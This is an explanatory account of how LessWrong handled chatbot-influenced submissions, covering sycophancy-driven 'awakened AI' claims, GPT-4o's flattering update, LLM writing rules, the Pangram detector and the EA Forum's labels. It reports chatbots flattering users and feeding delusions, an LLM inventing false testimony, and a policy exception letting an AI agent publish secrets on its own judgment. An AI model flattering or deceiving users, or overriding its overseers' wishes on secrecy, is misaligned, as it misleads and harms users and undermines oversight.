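Later in 2026, Raemon encountered another kind of case. Twice in one week, new users wrote that Claude had told them it urgently needed to talk to its creators, and asked for help posting its message. He still thought this was role-play, and connected it with one version of the model, Opus 4.7. But these users seemed less excited than the earlier ones and more worried about doing the right thing, so he felt bad about just telling them not to post. He also thought it possible that some future model really would try to contact its developers.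 He thought such a request would deserve attention if it came up unprompted, such as while the chatbot was building a web page, but not if it merely continued a long conversation about AI and existence.

### How an agreeable chatbot produces a belief

Raemon wanted a standard essay that moderators could send to people who thought they had awakened an AI. The staff commissioned *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, which appeared in July 2025. Its explanation starts with how developers make a chatbot.

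Developers first train a language model to predict how a text will continue. At that stage, if you give it the words "chili recipe", it may produce a recipe or a list of links to recipes, because both follow those words on web pages. The developers then train it to play the part of a helpful assistant and give replies that people rate highly. Learning to predict text has already made it very good at inferring things about a writer from small clues, so it can fit its replies to what a particular person seems to want.

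A user might ask, half in play, whether the chatbot has feelings it is not allowed to mention. The question suggests that the user would enjoy meeting a hidden mind, and the model replies as if it were one. The user takes the reply as evidence and asks a bolder question, which gets a bolder reply. One person quoted in the essay had taken it as a working assumption that the chatbot was conscious, and kept asking leading questions without noticing. Within weeks this person was in a mental health facility with psychosis, despite no personal or family history of mental illness.

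The same process can persuade someone that an idea is good. Praise is evidence only if a bad idea would have received less of it. Say that one in 1,000 amateur theories of physics is correct, and that a chatbot praises 99 percent of correct theories and 95 percent of wrong ones. (The numbers are invented.) After the praise, the chance that a given theory is correct is

0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 0.00104

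The chatbot's praise raises the chance that the user's idea is good only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 960, but the user, who has heard only the praise, may feel almost certain. Asking the chatbot to be "brutally honest" does not help, according to the essay, because a critic that attacks everything is as uninformative as one that likes everything. One reader replied in the comments that a score of 100 from a model that normally gives 75 to 85 was "a statistical signal of rare coherence", and that they had taken such scores seriously in their own work.

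OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) supports the ratings part of the explanation. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

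Flattery does not fully explain what these chatbots wrote. Many that claimed to have awakened used the name Nova, and one commenter had encountered a "Nova" in Claude 3 Opus as early as March 2024. If the models only reflected what each user wanted, the names should vary more. A comment on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* (2025) makes a similar point about GPT-4o, which often produced certain themes, such as recursion, and even certain symbols. The same ideas appearing in separate chats were not independent evidence, since one model had produced them all, but people who saw them there, and then in strangers' posts, concluded that they had found something real.

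Some readers also thought the essay too quick to say that the awakening "isn't real", given how uncertain experts are about consciousness. But whether an AI is conscious is a separate question from whether a conversation woke it up. One commenter argued that what people type into an AI probably doesn't much change how conscious it is, so a conversation would not have woken it. It is also unclear how often chatbots cause delusions. Scott Alexander asks in *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025) whether they drive people mad or merely attract people who were mad already. LessWrong's moderators cannot tell, because they meet these people only after the conversations.

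### The advice to authors

The essay advises anyone who still believes in their idea to stop using the chatbot, write the idea down unaided in a few sentences, and show it to other people. Using an LLM to correct typos is fine. Using one to translate is probably a bad idea, because readers will recognise the style and stop reading, and they mind broken English less.

This part drew the most pointed criticism. One commenter thought the essay combined two separate posts, one on how chatbots can bring on mental illness and one on why people shouldn't use them for editing, and that the cases of illness did little to support the second. Another added that somebody deep in a delusion is unlikely to ask whether translation is allowed. The essay links the two topics by arguing that a lot of approval from a chatbot drives a few people mad, while a little makes many people overrate their ideas. That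 is a reason not to ask a chatbot whether an essay is any good, but it doesn't rule out having one fix the grammar. The essay's case against grammar fixes rests instead on what suspicious readers will assume. The moderators had a practical reason to cover both topics together, because both kinds of author were getting the same rejection.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a companion piece for would-be discoverers, followed in September. Its warning signs include a long conversation or a chatbot with its memory switched on, no previous publications in the field, and words such as "quantum", "fractal" and "coherence". Another is a chatbot's assurance that the user's doubts show the discovery is valid, because the user then can't treat any doubt as evidence against it.

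The author then asks readers to do three things:

1. Give a summary to a leading model that has never discussed the idea, with memory off and without saying whose work it is. The suggested prompt asks whether the project is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether its author may be one of the people whom chatbots have fooled. Readers should decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, and should not take it back to the first chatbot for a rebuttal.
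2. Turn the idea into a precise prediction, record it publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest possible account, link to the data and the model's assessment, and politely ask for comments.

The first step seems to conflict with the earlier essay, in which the author calls a chatbot's verdicts on quality "pretty much fake", but the prompt removes clues a model could use to please the person asking. It may not remove enough of them. Someone could test this by running the prompt on 50 rejected submissions and 50 sound but little-known papers and counting how often the model tells them apart. Without such a test, a harsh answer might only reflect the prompt's hint that people have been fooled.

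A commenter called the second step bad philosophy of science, because scientists also make observations with no hypothesis in mind, build instruments, and find simpler explanations for existing results. The commenter would instead have asked whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to others. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that people who had been fooled would think any exception applied to them. The stricter rule makes sense as a quick way to sort claims, because many of the submissions eggsyntax had read could not be turned into a prediction at all. eggsyntax also opposed dismissing an idea merely because an LLM had helped with it.

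Reports from readers are mixed. The person with the theory about machine rights thanked the first essay's author for saving their life. Another reader read the warning about breakthroughs while working on a theory in the style of early cybernetics. They half decided that it did not apply because the AI had only organised their reasoning, and kept working with a sense of dread. The staff have not said how many rejected authors read either piece, or whether any later submitted something better.

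### Why they came to LessWrong

A user called Stephen suspected that chatbots were sending these people to LessWrong, and spent 20 minutes checking. Stephen asked Grok and ChatGPT through free accounts in private browser windows, tried another free chatbot, and then asked Claude and GPT-4o while logged in. All of them listed LessWrong as a place to post such material, and ChatGPT also listed the Alignment Forum.

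The logged-in answers are weaker evidence because Stephen had mentioned LessWrong in earlier chats, a problem the private windows avoid. He did not report asking about unrelated kinds of writing for comparison, and a handful of chats cannot show how many people follow the suggestion. But the result fits the staff's later report that visitors were arriving because chatbots had recommended the site.

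Stephen's result also changes what the rejected posts can show about the wider world. One member who read Raemon's figure of 10 to 20 a day was alarmed at what the number must be elsewhere, and began to wonder whether people should "seal it in a box" until somebody understood what chatbots were doing to their users. The result reassured this member a little. If chatbots direct such people to LessWrong in particular, the site receives far more than its share of them.

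Even so, the share of ChatGPT users who had such conversations is very uncertain. Fifteen people a day is about 5,500 a year, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so about one user in 90,000 would have submitted something. Another member guessed that for each person who posted, between 10 and 10,000 others had similar conversations and told nobody. The share would then be between one user in 9,000 and one in nine, which is absurdly high.

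### Did GPT-4o cause the jump?

The staff's chart of rejected posts shows a jump in March 2025, which they attributed to "the release of the super sycophantic GPT-4o". OpenAI's own dates do not support this. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI's release notes and its account of the flattering update give this sequence for early 2025:

| Date in 2025 | Change to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
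| 29 January | Update with more recent knowledge and more emoji |
| 27 March | Update meant to feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" |
| 24–25 April | Release of the flattering update |
| 28–29 April | Return to the previous version |

The version that OpenAI withdrew for flattery was available for less than a week, and only after the jump in rejections. The staff may have been thinking of the 27 March update, but that could have affected only the last five days of the month. To double March's total, it would have had to raise the daily rate of rejections about sevenfold immediately. Such a fast effect is even less likely because people need time to be persuaded and to write something up.

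The April update is less likely to have been the main cause of the longer rise, because OpenAI had withdrawn it by the end of that month and the number of such posts was still climbing in June. A broader version of the staff's claim is still plausible. OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while", so earlier versions may have had a milder form of the same fault, and the version it restored in April could have continued to prompt such submissions.

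A change in LessWrong's own rules is another possible explanation. The staff adopted the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in March 2025, the month of the jump. Moderators may then have rejected posts that they would have let through in February, which would raise the number of rejections even if submissions stayed the same. The policy cannot fully explain the jump, because according to its opening, posts and comments that looked machine-written were already increasing.

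ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly. *Hauke Hillebrandt's Shortform* lists 200 million weekly users in September 2024 and 400 million in February 2025, and OpenAI's April figure was 500 million. Growth like that would increase submissions steadily, not suddenly. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4o just got better, although I’m yet to notice a difference* (2025), a new image generator brought ChatGPT extra attention in late March, in the same week as the GPT-4o update, but both came too late in the month to explain a sudden jump.

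Of these, the new policy best fits the timing of the jump, while more users and a model inclined to agree with them better explain the continued rise into the summer. Daily counts would help separate these explanations. A jump on the day the policy took effect would suggest that the moderators caused it, and one in the weeks after 27 March would suggest that OpenAI did. The staff could also apply a single standard to every submission from January to June 2025, including those they accepted, and check whether the jump remains.

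## Rules on LLM writing and tests of detection

LessWrong adopted its first rule on machine-written text on 24 March 2025, according to *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a page on Gwern.net. That date weakens the case that the rule caused the month's jump in rejected posts. Only eight days of March remained, so moderators would have had to reject posts at almost five times the earlier daily rate to double the month's total. But they may have applied the same standards before writing them down. One user who commented on the rule thought it summarised existing practice and changed little.

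The Gwern.net page had earlier proposed a similar rule, under which people could post chatbot text as a labelled specimen but should improve any other chatbot text before posting it. Readers spend time on a comment because they assume its writer put some effort into it, and anyone who wants a chatbot's first answer can ask a chatbot themselves.

### The rule of March 2025

Under the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, established users could use an LLM as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value, met the site's usual standard and vouched for everything in the result. They had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid typical chatbot style. As a rough guide, they were expected to spend at least one minute on every 50 words.

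Authors could also put LLM text of any quality in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, as long as the post made sense without it. They could quote such text to discuss it, if they gave details such as the model and the prompt.

Moderators had only a few minutes for each new user and found style a very helpful shortcut, since they could not see whether an author had spent 20 minutes on an essay or understood all of it. One commenter worried that a vague prompt followed by careful proofreading would satisfy the rule. A staff member replied that the result would almost certainly fail on style, and guessed that no prompt someone could work out in under half an hour would hide the LLM style for long. But a moderator in the same discussion said that telling LLM writing from human writing had become a lot harder in the previous month or two.

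A year later the staff admitted that the style condition had made the rule "a de-facto ban on LLM use". They had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

Moderators and voters did not always agree about LLM-assisted writing. One user compared two of their own comments in the same discussion. The comment they wrote with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the comment they wrote alone had 1. A moderator preferred the unaided comment and thought the Claude-assisted one might have earned a warning.

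The rule was hardest on people who were not confident in English. One commenter, who had scored over 90 on TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, used an LLM to check grammar and technical terms. The ideas were their own, but they could not guarantee that the text would look human-written. A staff member replied that readers give up on such prose and that moderators could not investigate who deserved an exemption. The staff gave the same answer about disabilities. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint and suggested risking a few grammatical errors or asking a person to read the draft.

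### The exception for AI agents

The 2025 policy also covers AI agents that submit text themselves. An agent may normally contribute only if a person puts substantial thought and time into the text and vouches for it, and the main author must be an existing human account.

An agent may post on its own, however, if it has information that is not widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applies even if somebody wants the information kept secret. The exception is more likely to cover an agent that is the only copy of itself, is at least as capable as the best systems experts know about, and is unknown to the public. It seems intended for a secret model inside an AI company that has discovered something alarming. Messages that people submitted because Claude had asked to reach its creators would not fit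 the exception well, since Claude is a public product with many copies running.

One commenter wanted the exception to cover information that would benefit animals or AIs. Another pointed out that a developer worried about leaks could block LessWrong's address, and suggested adding an email address.

Moderators would also struggle to recognise a real case. They would have to decide whether an agent had written the message and whether the secret in it was true, after reading many dramatic messages from people who had prompted a chatbot into role-play. But a wrong rejection might not hide the information, since rejected posts usually remain public. The staff kept this part of the policy when they replaced the rest in 2026.

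### Content blocks and automatic rejection

LessWrong announced the current rule in March 2026, along with a new text editor, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The rule defines "LLM output" as text that an LLM wrote, even if a person revised it, and text that a person wrote but an LLM substantially edited. Authors must put LLM output either in an LLM content block, which is a marked section that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else.

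| What the author did | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted an essay from a chatbot | Only in a labelled collapsible section or as a quotation for discussion | In a content block |
| Rewrote a chatbot's draft heavily | Allowed if the author vouched for it and removed the chatbot style | In a content block |
| Let an LLM make light edits to their own draft | Allowed on the same conditions | Allowed as ordinary text |
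| Found facts or arguments with an LLM but wrote the text alone | Allowed if the author checked them | Allowed as ordinary text |

The table describes established users. For newcomers, the staff expected to reject most posts that consisted largely of content blocks. A stricter note on the older policy page bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

The rule leaves the meaning of "substantially" to the moderators, who wrote in a footnote that they would "know it when we see it". Habryka explained that an LLM could suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but that rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs was too much. The rule also counts text as LLM output if the author "borrows language" from a chatbot. When a user objected that it was hardly possible to avoid picking up useful terms from one, the staff replied that they meant whole phrases.

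The larger change was in enforcement. An AI-text detector now checks posts by approved users as well as newcomers, and the software automatically rejects any that score above a threshold. The staff lowered the threshold at the same time but did not publish the old or new figure. Text inside content blocks is exempt.

The rule has apparently stayed in force. In December 2026 Ruby still linked to the March announcement as LessWrong's LLM policy.

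Many readers had trouble seeing the content blocks. The staff marked them with a small label at each end and a slightly different typeface, because they did not want to discourage people from using them. The announcement included a block by Claude, and several readers thought that only the block's first paragraph was machine-written. One nearly wrote a comment accusing the staff of breaking their own rule. Habryka said the aim was to let curious readers find out who wrote a passage without constantly reminding them. But readers who do not notice the marking will not know to check, so a block this subtle does little for a first-time visitor.

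### Is LLM text testimony?

The staff based the 2026 rule largely on an essay by TsviBT (2025), *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. Its argument has four steps:

1. When people exchange words, they care about the thinking that produced the words, often more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, LLM text does not have that kind of thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore cannot do what human text does in communication.
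4. So nobody should share it as though a person had written it.

TsviBT argues that what an author was thinking matters even when two people publish exactly the same text, because readers use a text to learn about its author as well as its subject. An author who makes a claim stakes some reputation on it, can answer questions about it, and may correct it later. Readers also need to know where a claim came from. Suppose David decides to avoid Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David is relying on one source but thinks he has two. A chatbot's summary hides such connections, and nobody can question the people behind it.

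An LLM can also invent testimony. When one LessWrong moderator used a language model to continue a debate about near-death experiences, the model added a false claim that the moderator had been through more than five of them and so knew what they were like. This would have been a strong argument if true. The moderator said that smaller inventions of this kind happened all the time and were easy to miss.

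The second step is the most disputed. One commenter thought that anybody who had used an LLM could see that it does some thinking. TsviBT accepted that LLMs probably have the mental states needed for grammar or knowing capital cities, but denied that they have the deeper processes by which people form new concepts. Others replied with examples of models planning a task, looking things up and correcting themselves.

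LessWrong's staff avoided this dispute by dropping the second step. They think it is enough that the named author did not write the text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to admit that they did not write it and do not really believe it. TsviBT agrees that LLM text would not be the user's own testimony even if LLMs had minds.

The staff's version is easier to defend, but as one commenter pointed out, it applies equally to human ghostwriters, who were seldom a problem on forums because they cost far more than chatbots. This version is therefore a good argument for disclosing who wrote a text, but it doesn't show that the text is bad or that readers should ignore it.

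How much authorship matters also depends on the kind of text. A commenter imagined two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Anyone could easily check the number, so it would be just as valuable if an LLM had produced it. The other post collects accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam War veterans, and it would be worthless if an LLM had made them up. Most LessWrong posts fall between these cases, because they mix arguments that readers can check with reports of what the author saw, believes or found surprising.

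TsviBT also argues that people never have a good reason to post LLM text. If the text contains nothing surprising, posting it is pointless. If it is surprising and the poster has not checked it, they do not know that it is true. And if they have checked it thoroughly, they could write something better themselves. The last claim is the weakest, because checking an idea and explaining it well in English are different skills. TsviBT would rather read a clumsy attempt at a true idea than a polished version, but other readers may prefer the polished one.

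A post by a user called Buck soon tested the argument. Buck had used Claude Opus 4.1 to produce the post and then edited it substantially, and the moderators had promoted it as a Curated post. It contained personal statements, including one about how good his unsupervised time online as a teenager had been. Buck later published his original draft, and a commenter found two of these statements in it word for word. They were honest testimony even though an LLM had worked on the post, but readers could confirm this only by comparing the two versions, which they can't do for most posts.

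### Raemon's objection and Neel Nanda's

Raemon supported a rule for a different reason. He thought that by posting a text, people implicitly vouch that each statement in it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, and this mattered more to him than false statements beginning with "I". A chatbot's paragraph can waste the reader's time even if it is true and its user sincerely agrees with it.

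He therefore wanted content blocks to look like quotations, so that people skimming would not mistake them for the author's own text. He also wanted the site to advise most people against letting LLMs write for them, because he thought the great majority of those who believe they can do it well are mistaken. He expected to reconsider when LLM writing improved.

Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, objected that the rule treated careful and careless use alike. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. By his reading, the rule would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as LLM output, and he said he would instead have broken it or published them on his own blog. He proposed a tag with several levels to show how much an LLM had contributed.

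A staff member replied that a label such as "50% AI written" would not tell readers which statements were the author's testimony. Nanda then suggested declaring that he stood by a post as much as if he had written it himself. The staff member thought this was roughly the right standard but did not trust people to judge whether they met it. New users made such declarations every day about poor machine-written posts, and members with high karma made the same mistake less often, but still too often. Authors could, however, ask the staff to check a post before publication and let them leave out the blocks.

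Another user's experience supports the staff's doubts. This user had dictated two-thirds of a long series of posts and had Claude tidy the transcripts, without noticing any loss of quality. The user later reread the transcripts, found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand. The user mostly blamed the dictation for lacking detail, not Claude, but the tidying may have made the gaps harder to see.

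Nanda's posts turned out to be acceptable. Habryka had not thought about dictation when the staff wrote the rule, and said that a lightly edited transcript did not need a block. A moderator said that all four posts Nanda had linked to scored 0.0 on the site's detector, but had not examined them closely. Nanda suggested changing the wording to "written or dictated by a human", which seemed reasonable to the staff.

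Nanda's posts may have scored zero because he kept so much of his own wording that the detector was right to treat them as human. Or an LLM may have contributed enough for the written rule to apply, and the detector missed it. Nanda described the LLM's help as substantial and his own editing as anything from light to heavy, so the scores alone can't settle which explanation is right. But a zero is not evidence that an author worked without an LLM. In practice, the software enforces a rule against text that resembles typical LLM writing, which is narrower than the rule the staff published.

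### Ban or label?

One user wrote an essay opposing what they took to be a ban on substantial LLM use, and recommended an optional filter for "LLM Free" posts instead. Habryka replied that the new rule was almost strictly more permissive than the old one, since the detector skips text in content blocks. He was right about established users, but for a newcomer who relies on an LLM, the rule differs little from a ban in practice.

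Labeling LLM text can also discourage its use without forbidding it. Nanda expected to treat a content block as a sign that the text was probably "slop", the common word for worthless machine-written text. Another user joked that the blocks would show them whom to ignore. If many readers react this way, authors have a reason to hide an LLM's help, because those who disclose it will lose readers to those who don't.

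Blocks also don't suit some of the best writing that people and LLMs produce together. One commenter argued that good joint writing rarely divides into human and machine sections. Another noticed an LLM's style in some sentences of posts by Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who writes this way, but had always got great value from his posts.

Other critics wanted LessWrong to judge posts purely on merit. One called the restrictions "biochauvinism" and asked whether the site would also refuse good ideas from extraterrestrials. Another thought that someone could spend weeks guiding an AI through valuable safety research and readers would still treat the result like any pasted chatbot essay. This user suggested letting trusted members stake karma on such work and lose it if the work was bad.

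The moderators answer that judging merit takes time, and the number of LLM submissions leaves them little of it. In 2025 Raemon judged some LLM submissions to be about as good as the worst quarter of what the site accepted, which the staff already thought too weak. He guessed that LLM text would need to match at least the better half of human posts before it did more good than harm. A detector takes almost no time to use, so it helps moderators even if authorship is only a rough guide to quality. This defence depends on LLM writing being mostly bad, and it weakens as the models improve. Habryka accepted that the site would have to rethink its approach if LLMs began producing useful alignment research largely by themselves.

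### How well does the detector work?

LessWrong uses the detector Pangram, which is a trained AI model. According to Ronacher's *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), Pangram's developers collect texts they know people wrote and have an LLM write a new text on the same topic as each one. They also have the LLM edit parts of the originals. Pangram learns from these examples to label passages as human, AI or a mixture. Using the same topics for both kinds of text should stop it from learning false clues, such as that essays about consciousness are always machine-written.

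Pangram's developers say it mistakes 0.0041 percent of human texts for AI writing, about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34 percent of AI texts, about one in 300.

Ruby tested the first figure on LessWrong's archive in November 2026, because rejected users sometimes insisted that they had not used AI and he wanted to be fair to them. He chose 1,226 passages by 658 authors, all from before 2020, that seemed likely to fool Pangram, and it flagged none. It also flagged none of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT was released.

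Other people have found much the same. For *Scanning for Pangram errors*, VeryFinePrint (2026), who organises a community for romance readers, ran many stories from the fiction site Royal Road through Pangram. It detected no AI in those published before ChatGPT. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) responds to the claim that detectors are biased against African authors, who learn to write careful, grammatical English. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. The share it flagged rose slightly in 2024 and steeply in 2025 and 2026, which a bias against the journal's usual style would not explain.

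The true error rate could still be above zero. The last column gives the highest rate that would be reasonably consistent with each result, at 95 percent confidence:

| Human-written texts | Tested | Flagged | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong passages, before 2020 | 1,226 | 0 | 0.24% |
| LessWrong passages, 2020–2022 | 631 | 0 | 0.47% |
| *Pan African Review* articles, before 2024 | 150 | 0 | 2.0% |

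These tests show that Pangram makes few mistakes on older human writing, but they are far too small to confirm an error rate of 0.0041 percent, which would take about 73,000 human texts without an error. Pangram may also have been trained on some of the old texts and memorized that they are human, a possibility that VeryFinePrint set out to investigate. And people who read chatbot prose every day may have begun to write like it, so texts from 2019 may not represent how people write now. A fairer test would use new essays that people had written under supervision.

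The *Pan African Review* result is also only partly relevant to non-native speakers on LessWrong. It comes from finished journal articles, and some of the people who wrote them may have used English all their lives. Learning how Pangram treats people who are still learning English would require testing their unaided writing. If they have used an LLM to rewrite their English, a flag may be correct, and their complaint is then with the rule rather than the detector.

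Critics have also cited errors by other detectors. One quoted a 2025 study in which GPTZero gave long human-written essays an average 14.75 percent chance of being machine-written. That figure is an average score, not the share of essays that GPTZero wrongly flagged. If GPTZero flagged only texts that scored above 50 percent, that share might be far lower. The result is also not evidence about Pangram's accuracy.

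A better documented problem is that Pangram can give conflicting scores to the same text. A reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI for a section of about 300 words in an essay of about 5,000. deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, says that he used none. Pangram scored the section as entirely AI with high confidence, but scored the whole essay as entirely human. When deBoer split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram scored those as human too.

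DeBoer's case is compatible with a very low error rate. If readers check a million human passages and Pangram is wrong about one in 10,000, it will falsely flag 100 of them, and their writers will understandably complain. Ruby's passages had a median length of 320 words, close to the length of deBoer's section, and none produced the same error. But the case shows that a "high confidence" result can be wrong, and that the result can depend on where someone cuts the text.

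Text edited with an LLM is harder to assess. Ronacher thinks that people who use an LLM as a writing assistant will often find that Pangram scores their posts as 100 percent AI, even though the posts do not feel that way to them. Nanda also had an LLM's help but got scores of zero. To measure errors on such text, testers would first have to agree on how much editing makes a text "AI", and they would then need drafts with a full record of who changed what.

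### Wrong flags among 1,000 submissions

The chance that a flagged post is human depends on the share of submissions written by humans as well as on the detector's error rate, so a moderator cannot work it out from the error rate alone. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, discusses this difference between a detector's accuracy and what its result means for a single text. VeryFinePrint overlooked the difference, taking a false accusation rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being human. The rate is actually the share of human texts that the detector flags.

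Imagine 1,000 submissions from new users and 1,000 from established ones. In Ruby's 2026 samples, Pangram flagged 74 percent of new users' posts and 6 percent of established users'. If those figures are close to the true shares of machine-written posts, the newcomers wrote 260 of theirs themselves and the established users wrote 940. Suppose also that the detector misses 0.34 percent of AI text, as Pangram's developers claim. The table shows how many human texts it would wrongly flag at different error rates, and what share of all its flags they would make up:

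| False accusation rate | New users: human texts flagged | Share of flags | Established users: human texts flagged | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0041% (developers' figure) | 0.01 | under 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.06% |
| 0.24% (limit from Ruby's older passages) | 0.6 | 0.08% | 2.3 | 3.6% |
| 2% | 5.2 | 0.7% | 18.8 | 24% |
| 10% | 26 | 3.4% | 94 | 61% |

Even a mediocre detector is usually right when it flags a newcomer, because most newcomers' submissions are machine-written. The same detector would be much less reliable for established users, who write nearly all of their posts themselves. At an error rate of 2 percent, about one in four flags on their posts would be wrong. The staff therefore needed a very accurate detector before they extended automatic rejection to approved users. Ruby's results suggest that they had one, though he ran his test eight months after the change.

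LessWrong's error rate may differ from Pangram's because the site sets its own threshold, and lowering it in March 2026 put more human posts at risk of being flagged as AI-written. The staff could estimate how many human posts are wrongly flagged by publishing the threshold and counting successful appeals, though that count would miss newcomers who left without appealing.

### The EA Forum's labels

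The EA Forum has the same kinds of author and also uses Pangram, but it took a different approach. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) rejected both a ban and complete freedom. From 7 May 2026, authors had to say at the top of a post if an LLM had written significant parts of it. One user complained that this spoiled an essay's opening. Another feared that the disclosure would read as a warning and that people might write worse posts just to avoid having to include it. Tremlett said the policy was partly intended to make LLM drafting slightly less attractive.

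Author disclosure of AI use lasted only eight weeks. Some people added notes when they had used no AI or had used it only for research. Others posted low-effort machine-written text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. The moderators had been privately checking posts with Pangram and found it "remarkably accurate", but published no figures.

On 3 July the moderators ended the requirement and began labelling posts automatically. Depending on its Pangram score, a post gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators use broad score bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and they set the bands so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Comments and short notes are not labelled. Authors who disagree with a label can ask the moderators to review it.

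A false accusation does less damage on the EA Forum, where the post gets an unfair label but stays readable, than on LessWrong, where the software rejects it. When authors use them honestly, LessWrong's blocks for marking LLM text are more informative than an EA Forum label, because they show which passages came from an LLM, while the label describes the post as a whole.

Some members objected to judging posts by who drafted them. One argued that an author who rewrites an AI's mistaken research in their own words does more harm than one who checks the reasoning carefully and lets an AI write it up. Another compared using AI to write up ideas to senior researchers explaining their ideas to junior colleagues and having them write the article. A third member replied that they valued knowing they were talking to a person as much as they valued the quality of the ideas.

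The EA Forum also lets authors see their label before publishing, by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This spares honest authors a surprise, but it also lets others keep changing a machine-written post until the label disappears.

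## Users' own accounts: who welcomed the change and who left

Labels and detectors deal with how someone produced a post, but many readers minded its subject more and had been saying so since 2022. Most of their comments are in the replies to the staff's October 2022 post about the rise in AI posts and in a thread that a Lightcone employee opened in December 2023 to ask how people felt about LessWrong.

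Both discussions probably drew people with strong views. The staff member began the first by describing the flood of AI posts as worrying, which encouraged others to agree. The employee who opened the second wondered whether people had unvoiced "boiling feelings". The discussions are good evidence of why people were pleased or unhappy, but not of how many felt either way.

### Too much AI, or too little

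One reader said in 2022 that there were so many AI posts that they read almost none of them and visited the site less. Most posts they skimmed seemed to contain an idea they had seen before. Because few authors cited earlier work, the reader could not tell whether an author had something to add, was trying to explain a known idea better, or had unknowingly reinvented it. The reader wanted authors to say what they were building on, which would help people decide more quickly what to read even if the number of posts stayed the same.

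Other readers found AI posts frightening. One, a non-technical person in a rural area who had checked the site regularly since its relaunch, said that discussion of AI gave them severe anxiety. They had hidden the AI tag, but still saw so many untagged posts and passing references that they were close to blocking the whole site. Another reader agreed that seeing such posts was "often actively extremely upsetting". Gaps in the filter are a much bigger problem for these readers than for those who find AI boring.

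Someone replied that the anxious reader could probably help with the problem. The reader answered that this would mean risking their family's livelihood to be anxious all the time. The first person then mentioned large funders that had more money than places to spend it, including FTX, which collapsed the following month. A software engineer with three children, also in a remote area, doubted that these funders would match their current salary, since their experience would not transfer to AI research and they would be starting over.

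Other users wanted more posts about AI. One had been on LessWrong since the beginning and came almost entirely for the AI discussion, partly because the site had thoughtful members they often disagreed with. Another was annoyed at having to scroll past posts on other subjects. A third used the site daily for AI and found the other posts a temptation to procrastinate. No single mix of subjects could have satisfied both these users and those who wanted less AI, which is the best argument for the filters.

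Filtering out AI posts did not restore the atmosphere some users missed. One user had hidden the AI tag but still had to label stray AI posts themselves, and worried that the "semi-professionalized flavor" of AI writing discouraged more playful posts. Another felt "skittish" about posting on other subjects because they didn't see anyone else doing it. The number of posts on those subjects had held steady until then, so any such effect was either small or offset by posts from new writers.

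Some users pushed back with their votes, and one admitted to downvoting AI posts and upvoting other posts more readily than before. A critic replied that if LessWrong filled up with correct proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, they would want to filter the proofs out rather than downvote them. Another user thought it reasonable to downvote a subject that had become too common, since votes are supposed to express what people want to see.

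### Why some regulars wrote less

In the December 2023 thread, one regular writer said they had been less excited about LessWrong over the past year and a half than at any time since discovering it. They used to post strange ideas immediately, but had stopped because they expected a discouraging response. They said fewer people built on their ideas and more told them not to say such things.

This writer associated AI posts with unfalsifiable political claims and said that hiding the posts had not kept that attitude out of the rest of the site. But they also thought that radical ideas in any community become dogma over time, and that YouTube had a much larger audience than LessWrong. They were unsure how much the site had changed and how much they had changed themselves.

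Another member blamed newcomers who did not understand the site's way of reasoning, and had already given up on the EA Forum for the same reason. They had not had a long, deep discussion on LessWrong for ages, partly because they were busy and partly because they now expected less and gave up sooner.

A software developer found many AI posts too technical to judge, whereas Yudkowsky's early posts had needed only school-level knowledge. The developer could no longer honestly recommend LessWrong as a source of rational thinking because they could not tell whether much of it was right. They also wondered whether people were upvoting posts because the subject seemed important, even when they did not understand them. Another user thought it was "far too easy" for a mediocre AI post to get high karma, even on the Alignment Forum.

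Even people who worked on AI safety had mixed feelings. One was beginning to wonder whether the subject was crowding out everything else. Another came mainly for AI safety but disliked the groupthink, and wanted to split the site so that one half could be more technical.

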